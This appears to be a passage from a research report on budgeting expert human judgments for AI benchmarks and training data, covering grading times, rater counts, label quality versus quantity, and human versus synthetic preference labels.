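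Other judgments take about a minute. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked students and crowdworkers whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, to nobody in particular or to one specific person. In this kind of work, where grading is the same as doing the task, the annotators needed one to two hours per 100 comments, or 36 to 72 seconds each.

The closest match to the running example comes from Hisada and colleagues, who planned 15 minutes for each reviewer. In that time, a physician had to read a case, check about 13 grading criteria and decide whether one chatbot answer met each of them. That is about 35 seconds for each check or decision. If the reviewers kept to the plan, 15 minutes for a single pass-or-fail verdict seems reasonable and perhaps generous.

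METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has some of the most carefully recorded times for human baselines. Many of the baselines in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) came from *HCAST*, METR's collection of software tasks. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity did the tasks in the same computer environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating.

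METR's published task times are a poor guide to its costs because they are geometric means of successful attempts only. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), but the developer has paid for five hours, an average of two and a half per person. The geometric mean is a sensible measure of a task's difficulty when times differ severalfold, but a budget should be based on the ordinary average of all attempts, including failed ones.

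The table collects the times and costs. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Work on one item | Project | Time | Basis of the time | Reported cost | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: medical case, including review | Zheng and colleagues | 10 to 20 hours | approximate estimate | 640 yuan (about $91) | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| Writing: legal question | Shi and colleagues | 3 hours | reported average | – | $300 |
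| Writing: adapting a medical case, including review | Hisada and colleagues | 1 hour | planned | 11,000 yen (about $73) | $100 |
| Writing: screening an existing exam question | Zhang and colleagues | – | – | $0.62 | – |
| Grading: professional work | Patwardhan and colleagues | 109 minutes | recorded by software | $86 | $182 |
| Grading: chatbot answer, while checking the criteria | Hisada and colleagues | 15 minutes | planned | – | $25 |
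| Grading: pronoun label | Hartmann | 36 to 72 seconds | reported range | $0.41 | $1 to $2 |
| Baseline: professional task | Patwardhan and colleagues | 404 minutes | experts' own reports, checked by others | $361 | $673 |
| Baseline: reading before a research task | *TasteVal* | 4 to 16 hours | paid preparation | – | $400 to $1,600 |

### Why longer work takes longer to judge

Reading is a small part of grading. At 250 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes just over a minute to read and a 3,000-word report takes 12. Graders spend the rest of their time understanding the request, working out what a good answer would contain and checking the claims that could be wrong. A physician can often tell at once that a dose is too high, but an accountant who suspects an error in a tour budget has to open the spreadsheet and trace the figures back to the receipts.

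Longer tasks add time to every part of a judgment. There is more source material and there are more places to check for mistakes, including early mistakes that affect everything after them. Comparing two pieces of work means checking both. Detailed criteria also add time because each criterion requires its own small judgment. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to grade 285 answers against 30 criteria, which required 8,550 separate decisions.

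In *GDPval*, grading took 27% as long as doing the task. If the same share held for tasks of other lengths, a one-hour task would take 16 minutes to grade, which is close to the running example. A 40-hour task would take nearly 11 hours to grade, at about $1,080 per judgment. But there is no good reason to expect the share to stay constant. Someone can check a finished computer program quickly if it comes with reliable tests, while checking a legal opinion may mean repeating much of the research. The 27% average comes from one project, so a developer can use it to start a budget but should replace it with times from its own pilot as soon as it can.

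A small pilot can still give a misleading estimate because task times vary so much. Half of the 220 *GDPval* tasks took five hours or less, but the mean was 9.49 hours and the longest took 100. A developer that timed ten tasks could easily miss the very long ones and budget too little, because the total cost depends on the mean time.

### Speed, accuracy and fatigue

A shorter time limit saves money only if the judgments stay good. The *GDPval* graders spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time, while OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time on much simpler comparisons of chatbot answers. Spending a long time on each judgment therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, but the extra time wasn't necessarily wasted, because the two figures treat ties differently and the tasks have little in common.

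To measure how extra time affects the quality of expert judgments, researchers would need to have similar experts grade the same answers under different time limits. None of the projects in the table did that. The best evidence that time limits can be too short is still anecdotal, such as the case of the retail specialist who turned to chatbots for help as her limit shrank.

How developers pay also affects speed. A fixed price per item rewards people for rushing, and an hourly rate gives them no reason to hurry. METR added bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other people. Only successful attempts counted, so people gained nothing by rushing carelessly.

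Question writers for *GPQA*, a 2023 test of graduate-level science questions by David Rein and colleagues, earned bonuses when other experts in the field answered correctly and when skilled people from other fields answered incorrectly. The people from other fields could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. The bonuses gave writers a reason to make questions that were both correct and hard, but checking the questions was expensive because several other people had to attempt each one.

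Project managers clearly believe that fatigue causes errors. Zhang and colleagues spread each expert's work over 30 to 60 days for that reason, and Hartmann limited each person to 48 comments, or about an hour of work, with breaks whenever they wanted. Neither project reports how error rates change over a working day, so the cost equation can't include a figure for fatigue.

The precautions make grading take longer or require more people. The running example needs 250 hours of grading. If physicians grade for no more than two hours each evening after their hospital shifts, one person would need 125 evenings, while 20 people could finish in about a week. But each extra person adds to the cost of recruiting and training.

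### Whether AI help shortens the work

The largest apparent time saving from AI is in *JHealthBench-L*, which gave a specialist 30 minutes to prepare each case with help from GPT-5.5. Physicians writing cases for *ClinConsensus* took 8 to 16 hours per case. Most of that difference is probably not due to AI, because *JHealthBench-L* started from finished cases and had fewer than half as many criteria per case.

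The drafts were good. Specialists accepted GPT-5.5's version of 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Both reviewers, who didn't know which text came from the model, later approved 94% of the criteria without changes. Specialists must have saved some typing, but they still had to read everything, and where GPT-5.5 made substantial changes, its text was typically 15% longer than the plain translation.

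GPT-5.5 also estimated how much each case would need to change, which could have saved physicians reading time by letting them skip the easy ones. Its estimate for the criteria matched the first physician's in only 33 of 79 cases, so the team reviewed every case in full. Physicians also caught duplicate and overly demanding criteria that the model had missed.

*GDPval* provides a way to calculate when AI help is worth having. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. The expected time is:

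expected time = m + r + (1 − p) × h

The model saves time only if the time it takes plus the time to review its work is less than the time to do the task by hand multiplied by the chance that the model's work is good enough. If review takes 109 minutes and the task takes 404 minutes by hand, that chance has to be above about 27%.

GPT-4o beat the human expert 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made the work about 15% slower. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and would have made people 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone was 90 times faster than a person. Reviewing its output would have taken up nearly all the time saved. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each result. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that these estimates may be too pessimistic, since people would get quicker at reviewing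 and improve their instructions after a failed attempt.

This calculation is about doing the task with AI, and the case for using AI to help with grading is weaker. None of these projects timed the same experts grading with and without a model's help. A model could plausibly save time by finding the relevant page in a long document or flagging a suspicious number. But a tired grader might simply accept the model's opinion, and the developer would then be paying expert rates for the model's judgment. The objection is stronger for human baselines, which are meant to show what people can do without AI. METR threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

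### Yield: paying for work that can't be used

The cost equation divides by yield, the share of paid judgments that a developer can use, so a drop from 80% to 40% doubles the cost of each usable judgment.

In the pronoun study, Hartmann discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English. All 41 had been paid, so the price of 100 usable labels rose from $40.98 to $93.33. The students' labels cost $68.75 per 100, and Hartmann concludes that careful recruitment was cheaper per usable label.

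That conclusion doesn't hold if the students face the same test. Hartmann removed people who did worse than chance on the few comments that served as attention checks, then kept the more accurate half of those left, regardless of how well the rest had done. Only two of the seven students remained. Including the cost of the other five would raise the students' price to about $241 per 100 usable labels. Seven students are too few to support much of a conclusion about students in general, but the result does show that yield depends heavily on where a project sets its standard.

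The selection also needed an answer key. Hartmann made one by labelling the comments and comparing the labels with a colleague's. Developers usually hire experts because no such key exists, so they have to find bad work in other ways, such as having a second expert review it. Improving the yield then also increases the cost of review.

Some human baseline attempts also go unused. METR kept 286 successful baselines from roughly 460 attempts, or 62%. The true yield was probably higher, because some of the removed attempts were on tasks the study didn't use. If the yield were 62% and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each successful four-hour baseline would require about six and a half paid hours.

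Good work can also go unused. Zheng and colleagues left out cases on which existing models already scored above 50%, because easy cases do little to separate strong models from weak ones. Hisada and colleagues lost much less work. They dropped one of their 80 cases, a translation exercise that made no sense in Japanese, and couldn't use the grades for two others because the chatbot had answered a different version of the conversation.

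Review time varies just as much. In *ClinConsensus*, checking a case took about a quarter as long as writing it, while Hisada and colleagues planned as much time for review as for the specialist's own work. *GDPval* tasks went through an average of five human reviews before OpenAI used them.

A moderate allowance for the running example is 20% extra time for review and a yield of 80%:

c = $25 × 1.2 / 0.8 = $37.50

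The 1,000 usable judgments then cost $37,500 instead of $25,000. The two adjustments multiply because the developer also pays to review the judgments it throws away. If only 44% of the judgments were usable, as with the crowdworkers, each usable judgment would cost about $68.

Later calculations keep the simple $25 to show clearly what each new factor adds. Multiplying their labour costs by 1.5 adds this allowance for review and lost work.

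## How many items to judge and how many raters for each

If physician judgments cost $25 each, a developer with $25,000 can buy one for each of 1,000 answers, two for each of 500 or ten for each of 100. Judging more answers gives a broader picture of how the model behaves, while getting more judgments per answer reduces the influence of any one physician's opinion. The better choice depends mainly on what a new answer costs and what the developer wants to find out.

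### Estimating an average score

Suppose the developer wants the model's average score. Some answers are better than others, so a different sample of answers would give a different average. The size of that spread is the item variance, S. Physicians also differ over the same answer, and the size of that spread is the rater variance, R. If N answers each receive K judgments, the variance of the average is:

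variance = (S + R / K) / N

Judging more answers shrinks both parts of the variance, while collecting more judgments per answer shrinks only the part that comes from raters. Each extra rater also helps less than the one before. A second rater removes half of the rater variance, but a third rater removes only another sixth of the original amount. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) likewise reports that, with human raters of writing tests, reliability improves most when going from one rater to two.

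Leaving out set-up, the budget B has to cover N × (a + K × c), where a is the cost of making an item and c the cost per judgment. So N = B / (a + K × c), and the variance becomes:

variance = (S + R / K) × (a + K × c) / B

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on K: S × c × K, which grows with K, and R × a / K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the classical answer:

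best K = √((a / c) × (R / S))

The table applies this to a budget of $25,000, with each judgment costing $25 and both variances set to 1. In one case, each answer costs $75 to produce, for example because a physician has to write the question. In the other, new answers are free.

| Raters per answer | Answers at $75 each | Variance | Answers if free | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.0080 | 1,000 | 0.0020 |
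| 2 | 200 | 0.0075 | 500 | 0.0030 |
| 3 | 167 | 0.0080 | 333 | 0.0040 |
| 5 | 125 | 0.0096 | 200 | 0.0060 |

At $75 an answer, the best K is √3, or about 1.7, so the developer should hire two raters for each answer. That makes the margin of error only 3% narrower than one or three raters would. If answers are free, the formula gives zero, so the developer should use the minimum of one rater. Adding a second would raise the variance by 50% on the same budget.

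The formula assumes that every extra item or rater costs the same as the last. *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* covers the parallel choice between measuring more people and measuring each person more often, and it also allows for costs that change as the numbers grow. Changing costs are realistic for experts, since the twentieth cardiologist may be harder to recruit than the first. Raters with different prices, such as physicians and model judges, need a different calculation.

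Data from OpenAI's HealthBench give real variances for physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, each on whether a chatbot's answer met one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of items. Nearly all items had exactly two raters, so 22.5% is roughly the rate at which two raters disagree. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the rater variance is half that rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177, which leaves about 0.07 for differences between items.

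With those values, the best K at $75 an answer is 2.2. At the running example's price, a *ClinConsensus* case would cost $1,000 to $2,000 to write. If the developer used it to test one model, the best K would be about 8 to 11 physicians per answer. If ten models answer the same case, each model's share of the writing cost falls to $100 to $200, and the best K drops to three or four.

In the running example the answers already exist, so it is best to have one physician judge each answer. Based on the HealthBench figures, judging 1,000 answers once each estimates the pass rate to within about 2.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Having three physicians judge every answer triples the cost to $75,000 and narrows the margin to 2.0 points. Spending the same $75,000 on single judgments of 3,000 answers narrows it to 1.5 points. With 1,000 answers, the margin can't fall below 1.6 points, however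 many physicians judge each one.

### Picking the better of two systems

Often the developer only wants to know which of two systems is better. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that one label per item is best for this when the systems are binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes. A model judge that marks answers pass or fail is a binary classifier, so the theorem applies to a developer who wants to test two candidate judges against physicians' labels.

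In this set-up, a developer is choosing between two classifiers. Every item has a correct label, and each rater gives that label with a probability above one half. The developer buys an odd number of labels per item, takes the majority label and picks the classifier that matches it on more items. With a large enough budget, the developer is most likely to pick the better classifier by buying a single label for each item.

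To see why, suppose one classifier is right more often than the other by a margin ε, and each label is correct with probability q. The better classifier's expected lead in matches per item is:

expected lead = (2q − 1) × ε

If labels are 80% accurate, the lead is 0.6ε. A majority of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the lead to 0.79ε, an increase of 32%. But buying three labels per item leaves a third as many items, so the random error in the average grows by a factor of √3, or 73%. Three labels can't increase the lead by more than 50%, so they can't make up for the larger error.

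That argument only makes the result plausible. Dorner and Hardt proved it using Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the chance of a wrong pick falls as the sample grows. The proof covers only large budgets, so they also checked almost five billion combinations of settings by computer, some with just one item, and found no meaningful exception.

At ordinary budgets, labeling more items once each can be noticeably better than labeling fewer items several times. For example, suppose two classifiers are right 80% and 85% of the time, and the budget covers 1,000 labels that are each 80% accurate. By a normal approximation, single labels on 1,000 items identify the better classifier about 96% of the time, compared with about 90% for three labels on each of 333 items.

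The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Items are independent random draws, and raters make their mistakes independently.
- Label errors are no more common on items that only the better classifier gets right than on items that only the worse one gets right. This can fail if the worse classifier trained on part of the test set and learned its labelling mistakes.
- The accuracy of labels doesn't vary much more among the items that only the worse classifier gets right.
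- New items cost almost nothing.

Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for developers who need a classifier's exact accuracy. If the labels are 80% accurate, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would match only 74% of them, and adding items wouldn't remove that gap. The estimate of an average score didn't have this problem because its target was the physicians' average opinion.

They leave open whether majority voting could compete if a third rater joined only when the first two disagreed. At the HealthBench rate of disagreement, this would take about 2.2 judgments per item instead of 3. By the same rough reasoning, it would still do worse than single labels, because the lead would have to grow by 49% to make up for having fewer items but grows by only about 23%.

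### What disagreement costs

The formula for the lead can also put a price on disagreement. The number of items needed to detect a given lead is proportional to 1 / (2q − 1)². If two raters make independent mistakes, they disagree at a rate d = 2q(1 − q), and the expression simplifies to:

extra cost factor = 1 / (1 − 2d)

When physicians disagree 22.5% of the time, a comparison needs 1.8 times as many judgments as it would if they never made mistakes. Instead of 1,000 judgments it takes about 1,800, which raises the cost from $25,000 to about $45,000. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed about 27% of the time, so the factor for them is 2.2.

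This calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, which is too simple for medicine. But many of the disagreements in HealthBench may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was ambiguous. If clarifying the questions cut the 28.0% rate to 13.2%, a comparison would need about 40% fewer judgments. Rewriting unclear questions may therefore be a better use of money than hiring a second rater, although they explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain.

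### Ranking many systems

A study of professional translators' ratings also supports collecting one judgment per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected three ratings of every translation that 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems made of 181 documents. They simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and measured how often a second study preserved the direction of every significant difference in the first. For the same total number of ratings, rating each translation once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating each one twice on half as many documents.

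When the same translator graded every system's version of a document, English-German rankings were roughly twice as stable as when raters were assigned without restriction. A harsh translator then marks all the systems down alike, instead of only the ones they happened to be assigned. Riley and colleagues studied only rankings, so their result doesn't show that single ratings measure a system's absolute quality well.

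A developer with many models can also save money by collecting fewer judgments of the weak ones. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) propose judging all models briefly, then dividing the remaining judgments according to each model's current rank. In one version, a model's share is proportional to 1 / rank, so with ten models the top one gets about 34% of those judgments and the bottom one gets 3%. In simulations on translation data, this improved the ranking of the top models for the same budget. The method suits a developer choosing which model to release, but it provides little evidence about what is wrong with the others.

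### When more than ten raters help

Two studies from Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research give very different advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) looked at numerical ratings, such as how toxic a comment is on a five-point scale. It found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common metrics, and that with a fixed budget as many as 100 per item could be worthwhile. With 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference in mean absolute error (the average gap between a model's ratings and people's) took at least 25 raters per item. Those 25,000 judgments would cost $625,000 at the running example's price.

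Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a much smaller total for data in categories, such as toxic or not toxic. They fitted a simulator to real ratings and created two artificial models, one that answered as people do and one that did the same with some random noise added. They varied the total number of judgments from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 to see when a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

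The table gives the smallest budget that worked when noise made up 30% of the worse model's behaviour, and the best number of raters at that budget. Accuracy measures how often a model matches the majority verdict. Total variation measures how closely the spread of the model's answers matches the spread of people's answers.

| Data | Accuracy: judgments | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: judgments | Total variation: raters per item |
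|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough on at least one metric, usually with more than ten raters per item. But for accuracy, one or two raters per item were best in four of the five datasets, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt.

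Most of the conflict comes from different aims. Suppose 55% of physicians would pass one answer and 95% would pass another. Both answers would pass by majority vote, but a developer may want to know that the first is controversial. A single verdict can't show this. For an evenly split answer, the standard error of the pass rate is 16 percentage points with ten verdicts and 5 points with 100. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) discuss their work with Pandita and also recommend more items to measure agreement with the majority and more raters to measure the range of opinion.

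The tasks differ too. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has a correct label, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive. But a subjective task doesn't by itself justify many raters per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which forecasts how panels of people will label emotions, found that spreading a budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and by a significant margin at 14 of them. The first extra vote on an item improved the forecast about three times as much as the second.

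The design of Pandita and colleagues' simulator may also explain part of the apparent benefit of many raters. It adds the same proportion of noise to the worse model's behaviour on every item, so almost any item can reveal the difference. Real models often do equally well on most questions and fail badly on a few, and finding those failures takes more items. The simulator also draws as many answers from each model as there are raters, so some of the gain comes from extra model output, which costs a developer very little.

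The biggest practical weakness is the small number of items. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 judgments cover just eight comments. Eight questions couldn't represent what patients ask a medical assistant, whatever the statistical test showed. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their recommendations on newly collected data, which they say was beyond their budget. The figure of 1,000 is best read as enough to detect a large difference in how well two models reflect opinion when the items resemble one another.

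### When the pool of experts is small

Both simulations treat each judgment as coming from a new, anonymous person. In practice, one rater judges many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. A May 2026 follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues), kept track of who gave each rating. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the budget needed rose from 500 judgments to 2,500 when the metric was accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 when it was mean absolute error.

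The best number of raters for mean absolute error also rose, from 9 to 20 for toxicity and from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety. The best number for safety may be higher, because 100 was the highest number tested. When the models differed less, accuracy on the safety data never reached significance, even with 50,000 judgments.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains the general problem. Errors that come from individual raters shrink only as the number of raters grows, however many items each one judges. For an average score, this adds a term to the variance:

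variance = (S + R / K) / N + L / J

Here L is the variance in leniency between raters, which has to be subtracted from R so that it isn't counted twice, and J is the number of different raters. Borgohain and Mariathas put L at 0.0043 for the HealthBench physicians. That is only 2.4% of the total variance, but in a small pool of raters it outweighs everything else. The table shows the 95% margin of error on a pass rate when each answer is judged once and each physician judges the same number of answers.

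| Physicians | 1,000 answers ($25,000) | 10,000 answers ($250,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±13.1 points | ±12.9 points |
| 5 | ±6.3 points | ±5.8 points |
| 20 | ±3.9 points | ±3.0 points |
| 100 | ±2.9 points | ±1.5 points |

The earlier margin of 2.6 points would in effect require a different physician for every answer. With five physicians, spending another $225,000 on more answers barely improves the estimate. Going from five physicians to 20 helps far more and adds only $4,500 in training costs, at three paid hours per added physician. These margins are rough because the physicians judged different cases, and some of their apparent leniency may come from the cases they received.

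Even if each answer gets only one judgment, a developer should divide the answers among as many qualified physicians as it can afford to recruit. When comparing two models, it should have each physician grade both models' answers to the same questions, so that the physician's general leniency cancels out. A physician who dislikes one model's style would still distort the comparison, and only adding more physicians can reduce that effect.

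A few repeated judgments are still worth buying at the start. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample while a developer is writing the instructions and choosing raters. Two physicians' verdicts on each of 100 answers would cost $5,000 and give a first estimate of the disagreement rate. The developer can use that estimate and the pass rate to work out R and S and choose K for the main test. Frequent disagreement may also mean that the instructions need rewriting before anyone grades the other 900 answers.

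Measuring the full range of expert opinion costs much more. A panel of 100 physicians could all judge the same ten answers for $25,000, but training them would cost another $30,000, and some specialties may not have 100 people willing to do it. Ten physicians could judge 100 answers for the same $25,000, with only $3,000 for training, but the share of physicians who would pass any one answer would remain uncertain by up to about 30 percentage points either way.

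## Few good labels or many cheap ones for training

A physician's mistake in training data affects what the model learns, while one in a test only makes the score less reliable. A developer with $25,000 to spend on training labels could buy 1,000 from physicians at $25 each, 10,000 from less qualified people at $2.50 each, or 2.5 million from another model at a cent each. Which purchase produces the best model depends on the budget, what the model has already learned, and whether the cheaper labels repeat the same mistakes.

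### When cheap labels win and when they lose

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked for the best way to divide a labelling budget. They turned public collections of language questions into yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science exam question is right or whether a sentence is grammatical. The correct answers included in the collections served as the good labels.

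The cheap labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, which stands in for any cheap, less accurate annotator. After training on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of each task, it produced less accurate labels for those examples and up to 50,500 new ones. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, then learned from these labels.

Mallen and Belrose invented the prices, $1 for a good label and $0.10 for a cheap one. The pattern changed little when they tried other prices for the cheap labels. Their main method trains the larger model on cheap labels first, then on good labels for different examples.

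The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three of the tasks, where guessing would score 50%. The label counts are estimates from rounded shares. The last column gives each budget in dollars, using the running example's prices of $25 for a good label and $2.50 for a cheap one.

| Budget | Good labels | Cheap labels | Accuracy | Budget at $25 per good label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
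| $17 | 0 | 170 | 60% | $425 |
| $65 | 0 | 650 | 70% | $1,625 |
| $257 | about 135 | about 1,220 | 77% | $6,425 |
| $1,025 | about 980 | about 420 | 82% | $25,625 |
| $4,097 | 4,097 | 0 | 87% | $102,425 |

A developer with very little money does best to buy only cheap labels. A budget of $65 buys 65 good labels, too few to train the model properly, or 650 cheap ones that are right more often than not. With a larger budget, the best plan is a large batch of cheap labels followed by a smaller batch of good ones. Averaged over five tasks, this was true from $256 to $512. From $1,024 upwards, the developer could afford enough good labels that the cheap ones weren't worth buying. Mallen and Belrose call the three ranges quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant.

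The mixed range exists because cheap labels help a lot at first and then less and less, as the model learns what they can teach. The developer should switch to good labels once:

gain from one more good label / $1 > gain from one more cheap label / $0.10

At these prices, a good label has to add more than ten times as much accuracy as a cheap one.

Buying more cheap labels eventually stops helping, probably because their mistakes are not independent. A small model that misreads one kind of question mislabels it thousands of times, and the larger model can learn the error as if it were correct. By the (2q − 1)² rule for comparing two classifiers, which assumes independent mistakes, cheap labels would have been the better purchase at every budget. Under that rule, a label that is 70% accurate is worth 0.16 of a perfect one, and at a tenth of the price it gives 1.6 times as much information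 per dollar.

Mallen and Belrose also tried to get more out of each label. Putting two worked examples into every prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65, and it hardly mattered whether those examples had good or cheap labels. Another method trained the model on cheap labels first, then used the good labels for the examples it was least sure about. At $257, this gave 79% instead of 77%, a gain no larger than the spread between repeated runs. At $1,025, there was no gain. Experts would also have to wait for the first stage of training to finish before they could start labeling.

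### How far small tasks speak for expert work

In these tasks, the model mostly had to learn what the question was, since its earlier training had already taught it most of the answers. Larger models needed even fewer labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, 256 good labels were enough to bring out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 knew, while 1,024 didn't reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% after ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so cheap labels couldn't help at any budget. OpenAI's training methods, rather than the model's size, may explain some of that result.

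A few dozen physician labels might be enough to train a medical model to report the right dose if it has already learned that dose. If a new treatment guideline contradicts what the model learned, it may need many more labels, and we can't estimate how many from an experiment on eliciting existing knowledge.

The good labels were also better than any a developer can buy, because they were correct by definition. The HealthBench physicians disagreed at a rate that corresponds to labels that are about 87% accurate, if their mistakes are independent. The cheap labels may be unrealistic too, because they came from a small model, whose mistakes may not follow the same pattern as a layperson's. A layperson who grades medical answers will tend to approve the ones that sound confident, and a model can get very good at sounding confident.

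The price of the cheap labels leaves out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model. This makes sense if the model represents a cheap human annotator. But a developer that used such a model to make its labels would first have to spend $8,000 on correct ones, nearly twice the largest budget in the table.

Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that tasks that challenge human experts may behave differently, and that they didn't test accuracy above 99%, which a developer might want for drug doses. Expert work probably has a mixed range too, but it is unlikely to start and end at the same dollar amounts.

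### The same money on human and synthetic preferences

The price gap is now much wider than ten to one. *Human or Synthetic?* puts human preference pairs at $1.30 each. A synthetic pair, in which models write the conversation and choose the better answer, cost 1.02 cents for general helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization.

To make the synthetic pairs, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave an 8-billion-parameter model a random persona and had it write both sides of a conversation, ending with two candidate answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the answers 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority verdict became the label. Those comparisons made up about 99% of the cost. On an average helpfulness pair, 92% of the votes agreed with the majority, so most of the money went to votes that repeated the same verdict. Using one vote would cut the cost to about a twentieth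 of a cent per pair, but the labels would be noisier.

| Spending | Human pairs at $1.30 | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Physician pairs at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 40 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | 520 |

The team trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) on each dataset. The models were first trained to imitate the preferred answers, then trained with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. A model judge then compared their answers on 2,048 test items with reference answers. The win rate is how often the judge chose the trained model's answer over the reference.

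Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, and results then levelled off. But when the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo-3's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. One small model wrote all the synthetic conversations, so those after the first few thousand probably contained little new.

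Models trained on $1,000 worth of human helpfulness pairs were barely better than untrained ones. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never matched the best synthetic result for any of the three models.

A small amount of human data could be worse than none. Qwen-2.5's win rate in summarization comparisons fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human pairs. It took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to recover its original rate. The team suggests that training on a small dataset damaged a skill the model already had, and that improving the skill required more data.

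The source of the human data also mattered. Training on a dataset that takes its preferences from votes on Reddit comments left all three models worse than before. With HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines, results improved steadily as the budget grew.

### Whether the comparison holds for experts

The $1.30 price is for a crowdworker's label. Varying it between $1.00 and $1.60 changed the results little, but a physician's verdict at $25 costs 19 times as much, and 10,000 of them would cost $250,000. If physicians' labels improved a model no more than crowdworkers' labels do, synthetic data would have an even larger advantage. Developers hire physicians because they expect their labels to improve the model more, but that can't be tested with everyday chat or summaries of Reddit posts.

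The human and synthetic datasets differ in their answers as well as their verdicts. The human summarization data dates from 2020, while the synthetic answers come from a much newer model. Since the trained models imitate the preferred answers, some of the synthetic data's advantage may come from better writing. A developer that paid people to compare answers from a current model might get more for its money.

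The scoring raises a larger doubt, because one model chose the training labels and another judged the results, and the two could share preferences that people don't have. The team checked the second judge against two of its own members on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. These percentages have a margin of error of about 12 points. The judge seems to be a reasonable stand-in for a person in general, but the check doesn't establish that it treats models trained on human and synthetic data equally.

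Answer length is one possible source of bias. The judge's instructions for summaries strongly favoured brevity, and models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those trained on human data averaged 213. But length can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on a mixture of both wrote the shortest summaries, at 37 tokens, and still scored worse than models trained on synthetic data alone.

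In *HRLAIF*, an early experiment with AI feedback, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts. This cost 0.32 yuan per prompt, or about an eighth of a US cent for each of the 36 pairs of answers. Using three human annotators per pair would have cost 6.3 yuan, or about 90 US cents, per pair. Li and colleagues put the human cost at about 150 yuan per prompt, although 36 pairs at 6.3 yuan come to 227. By either figure, human comparisons would have cost more than 450 times as much.

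Human evaluators more often preferred the answers after training, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 of the 240 test prompts. GPT-3.5 had rewarded attractive style and often missed wrong answers. Its labels matched people's 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on maths and 48% on multiple-choice questions.

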